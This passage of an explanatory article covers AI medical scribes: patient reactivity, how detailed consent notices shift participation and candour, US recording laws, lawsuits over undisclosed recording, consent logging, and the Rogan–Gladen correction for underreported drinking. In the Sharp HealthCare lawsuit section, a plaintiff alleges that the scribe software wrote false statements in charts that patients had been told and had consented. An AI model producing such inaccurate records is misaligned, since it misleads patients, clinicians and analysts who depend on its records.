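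A settling-in period means running the observer for a while before using its data. The clinicians in Tanzania seemed to have largely stopped reacting within 15 consultations, but patients encounter a scribe far less often than doctors do. If a doctor sees 15 patients a day, leaving out the first five-day week discards 75 visits, but the 76th patient may still be encountering the scribe for the first time. Leaving out each patient's first recorded visit would deal with that, but it would also exclude everyone who came only once.

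Waiting helps only if people get used to the observer. Bernstein's assembly workers had been visible to managers for a long time and still hid their shortcuts. A clinic should therefore compare behaviour with and without the scribe again at the end of the settling-in period.

Some facts are easier to collect outside the recording, so patients could answer questions about drugs, alcohol and sex on a confidential form that the scribe never processes. The older research on computer forms and sealed envelopes supports the general idea, but it did not involve AI scribes. Doctors can use the answers in treatment only if they see the form, but that makes it less private, so the clinic has to choose and tell patients whether their doctor will see it. A form also doesn't help researchers who want to know how patients talk about drinking, because it records only whether they drink.

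### How much to tell people

More detailed notices may lead fewer people to agree. Lawrence and colleagues gave patients a brief description of the scribe, and 84 of the 103 (81.6 per cent) consented. When they added details of the AI features, data storage and corporate involvement, only 57 (55.3 per cent) did.

These were survey answers, not decisions at a real visit. Lawrence and colleagues do not say they assigned the wordings at random, and they caution that their study cannot identify causes. Some patients may have reconsidered because they were asked twice. Refusals could also be much rarer in practice, as they were at Kaiser.

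Still, at least 27 patients accepted the scribe as first described but rejected it when they learned more about how it worked. A clinic that used the brief wording would have recorded them. The fuller wording lets patients make an informed choice, but the recordings then represent fewer patients and perhaps a less typical group.

The effect on the data also depends on how openly the remaining patients talk. The table uses invented figures for a clinic with 1,000 patients, 200 of whom drink heavily. In this example, heavy drinkers are more likely than others to refuse after a full notice, but those who accept are more candid because the notice promises early deletion.

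| | Brief notice | Full notice |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who agree | 820 | 550 |
| Heavy drinkers among them | 150 (18.3%) | 80 (14.5%) |
| Heavy drinkers who tell the doctor | 90 (60%) | 60 (75%) |
| Share of recorded patients who disclose heavy drinking | 11.0% | 10.9% |

The notice made the recordings more candid and less representative, and the two changes almost cancelled out, so an analyst with only the transcripts would think it had made no difference. A full notice could also make patients more guarded even when they accept, for instance if they dislike a company's involvement but don't want to refuse. Lawrence and colleagues did not measure what patients said after either notice.

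The full notice is usually better, even for the data. A clinic can count the people who decline, compare their ages and reasons for booking with everyone else's, and invite them to fill in an anonymous form. A vague notice keeps people in the dataset who would object if they knew more, and they may become more guarded when they learn what it left out.

Pressing people to agree is worse still. Gerke and Simon describe a fictional patient who refuses an AI scribe because they want to ask about their use of cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms. The doctor says the clinic relies on the technology for its documentation and asks whether anything specific is worrying them. The patient gives in, then says they have no other questions. The clinic's refusal rate has gone down, but the patient leaves without the advice they came for, and nothing in the transcript shows this. If the doctor had offered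 an ordinary visit without the scribe, the dataset would have had one fewer recording, but the patient could have asked their question.

Patients disagree about when they want to be told about an AI scribe. In the survey for *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology*, 43 per cent preferred to learn about it when making the appointment, 32 per cent on reaching the exam room and 15 per cent on arriving at the clinic. Early notice gives people time to think, but also time to cancel or to plan what to leave out. The survey had a selection problem, as only about 21 per cent of the patients invited completed it, and 87 per cent of those who did were over 50, compared with about 45 per cent of the clinics' patients.

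Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients about the scribe before the visit and asking for their consent again just before the recording starts. Gerke and Simon suggest a short video about the benefits, the risks and how the hospital protects the data. Neither paper tested its proposal. Repeated consent also takes time. One New York doctor, counting every second of the visit, called "a consent plus an explanation" a waste of time. Some patients don't want the information either. Of the 54 British patients who answered the question, 28 wanted to be told about the scribe, 13 did not mind and 13 would rather not be told.

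### Why secret recording is not a general remedy

Recording people without their knowledge would prevent both reactivity and refusals, but it is often illegal. In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's *Penal Code Section 632* (2024) makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation, including one held face to face, without every participant's consent. New York generally requires only one party's consent and has no law specifically about AI scribes, according to CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026).

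Some states now require notice but not consent. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 649* (2026), clinicians must tell patients aloud before recording any part of an appointment for AI to transcribe. Those who don't may face discipline from their licensing board. The first version, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), would have required verbal consent and an opt-out. The final version took effect on 1 August, according to the bill history in the Louisiana Legislature's *HB475* (2026).

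Since 22 June 2026, Rhode Island has required providers to notify patients when AI documents a visit and to check what it writes. A separate law requires written consent when therapists use AI in recorded sessions (Nixon Peabody, *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare*, 2026). The notice rule leaves providers some freedom over how to tell patients (Data Protection Report, *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law*, 2026). Transcripts pooled from several states could therefore list all patients as notified, even though those in one state heard a spoken explanation and those in another were told some other way.

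HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, has no specific rule on telling patients about AI scribes, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* (2026). Gerke and Simon think informed consent law probably doesn't require it either, because a scribe that only documents the visit is not a treatment. Wiretapping laws may require it, however. Gerke and Simon describe a chiropractor whose patients had agreed to recording for medical purposes. He used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law. Anyone reusing recordings for research or training should check that people agreed to that purpose.

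Another difficulty is that secret recordings tend to come out, as a lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare in San Diego illustrates. De Marco (2025) describes the complaint in a KPBS report, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*. The plaintiff, Jose Saucedo, alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge, an AI scribe, to record his appointment in July 2025 without telling him. He says he found out by reading his medical notes. He also alleges that the software wrote in charts that patients had been told about the recording and had consented. The complaint estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp told KPBS it could not comment on pending litigation.

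Other patients have since sued. In the *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in a federal court in April, three patients accuse Sutter Health and MemorialCare of recording visits without meaningful, informed consent. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the case is at an early stage and that complying with HIPAA may not protect a provider from such claims. Recording office meetings has also led to litigation. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed some claims over Otter.ai's notetaker but let others about interception and eavesdropping proceed, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). The decision does not establish that the company broke the law.

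Even where secret recording is legal, it gives an unobserved baseline only until people learn about it. Patients who have discovered one hidden recording may suspect another at every later visit, recorded or not, which would leave the clinic without a baseline.

People can instead agree in advance to recording at times they won't know about, as the four doctors filmed by Pringle and Stewart-Evans did. This removes much of the secrecy but may put people on their guard all the time. In a state like California, both the doctor and the patients would have to agree.

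### What to record about each visit

Whoever collects the data should note, for every eligible visit, what the patient was told and when, whether the recorder was off for any part of the visit, and who declined recording or switched it off. With this log, the analyst can estimate how much selection there was and avoid mixing visits where people knew about the AI with visits where they did not, but keeping the log does not make anyone more candid.

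The clinic should record in the log how it knows that a patient was aware of the recording. If Saucedo's allegation is right, the consent statements in Sharp's charts were false, and an analyst who trusted them would correct for withholding by patients who didn't know they were being recorded. The clinic could estimate how accurate the log is by asking a random sample of patients after their visits whether they knew about the recording.

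This takes staff time, and the log itself can be sensitive. If it shows that a patient stopped the recording two minutes into a conversation about their marriage, a reader might guess why. The clinic can limit the risk by storing the log separately from patients' names and giving analysts only the length of each pause and a broad reason for the visit.

### Correcting a total

If analysts know how often people disclose a characteristic, they can estimate its true frequency from the records. The usual method is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists use to allow for imperfect medical tests. It requires the sensitivity, which is the share of people with the characteristic whose records show it, and the specificity, which is the share of people without it whose records leave it out.

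The records contain two kinds of entry for heavy drinking: heavy drinkers the record correctly identifies, and other people it lists by mistake. So:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 12 per cent of patients have a record of heavy drinking, nobody has one by mistake, and 60 per cent of heavy drinkers tell the doctor. Specificity is then 1 and sensitivity is 0.6, so the estimated share of patients who drink heavily is 0.12 / 0.6, or 20 per cent. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumptions.

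| Sensitivity | Estimated true rate if specificity is 1 | Estimated true rate if specificity is 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.0% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| 0.7 | 17.1% | 14.7% |

A few false entries matter about as much as a sizeable error in sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.98, the software wrongly lists 2 per cent of patients who don't drink heavily as heavy drinkers, perhaps because it takes a husband's remark about his wife's drinking to be about his own. For rare conditions, the formula can give an impossible result. If only 1 per cent of records mention a condition and specificity is 0.98, the estimated true rate is negative, because false entries alone should have produced mentions in about 2 per cent of records.

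The arithmetic is well established, but the correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of sensitivity, which has to come from outside the records. The NYU Langone figures on self-censorship can't supply it because they only measure stated intentions. A clinic could estimate it by giving 500 randomly chosen patients a laboratory test for heavy drinking. If the test identified 100 heavy drinkers, 60 of whom had told the doctor, the estimated sensitivity would be 0.6, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 0.7. Even if the test were perfect, the true rate of heavy drinking could then plausibly be from 17 to 24 per cent.

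In this example, the clinic would not need the correction for the period it tested, because 100 heavy drinkers among 500 patients already gives a rate of 20 per cent. The correction is useful when the clinic applies the sensitivity to thousands of other visits with the same scribe and notice. But the sensitivity can go out of date. If patients get used to the scribe and 70 per cent of heavy drinkers now tell the doctor, the recorded rate rises to 14 per cent. A clinic still using 0.6 would estimate 23.3 per cent, although drinking had not changed.

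An anonymous survey is cheaper than a laboratory test, but some people may hide their drinking from both the doctor and the survey. Suppose 120 of 200 heavy drinkers tell the doctor and also admit it in the survey. Of the 80 who don't tell the doctor, 40 admit it in the survey. The survey therefore finds 160 heavy drinkers, 120 of whom told the doctor, which makes the sensitivity look like 0.75. The correction gives 16 per cent, which is closer to the true 20 than the recorded 12 but still too low.

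Groups that disclose at different rates need separate corrections. In the earlier example of two groups that drank equally, the records showed heavy drinking in 15 per cent of group A and 9 per cent of group B. Dividing each figure by its group's disclosure rate (0.75 for A and 0.45 for B) gives 20 per cent for both. Dividing both figures by the average rate of 0.6 gives 25 and 15 per cent, so group A would still appear to have more heavy drinkers.

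The correction also covers only the people in the records. If heavy drinkers were more likely to decline the scribe, the analyst has to add an estimate for those who declined, ideally from the same test or survey.

The same formula works for exam flags. In the earlier example with 10,000 honest candidates and 100 who copied, the software flagged 180 people, or about 1.8 per cent. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.99, the correction gives the true share of about 1 per cent. It doesn't show which 80 of the 180 flagged candidates copied, or which 20 copiers the software missed.

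Medical records have the same limitation. If 12 per cent of 1,000 patients are recorded as heavy drinkers and the estimated true rate is 20 per cent, about 80 of the 880 patients with no such record are also heavy drinkers. Each of the 880 has, on average, a 9 per cent chance of being one of them. A health service can use the estimate to decide how many counselling places to fund, but a doctor could not use it to tell which patients need one, and a developer could not use it to tell which records to relabel.
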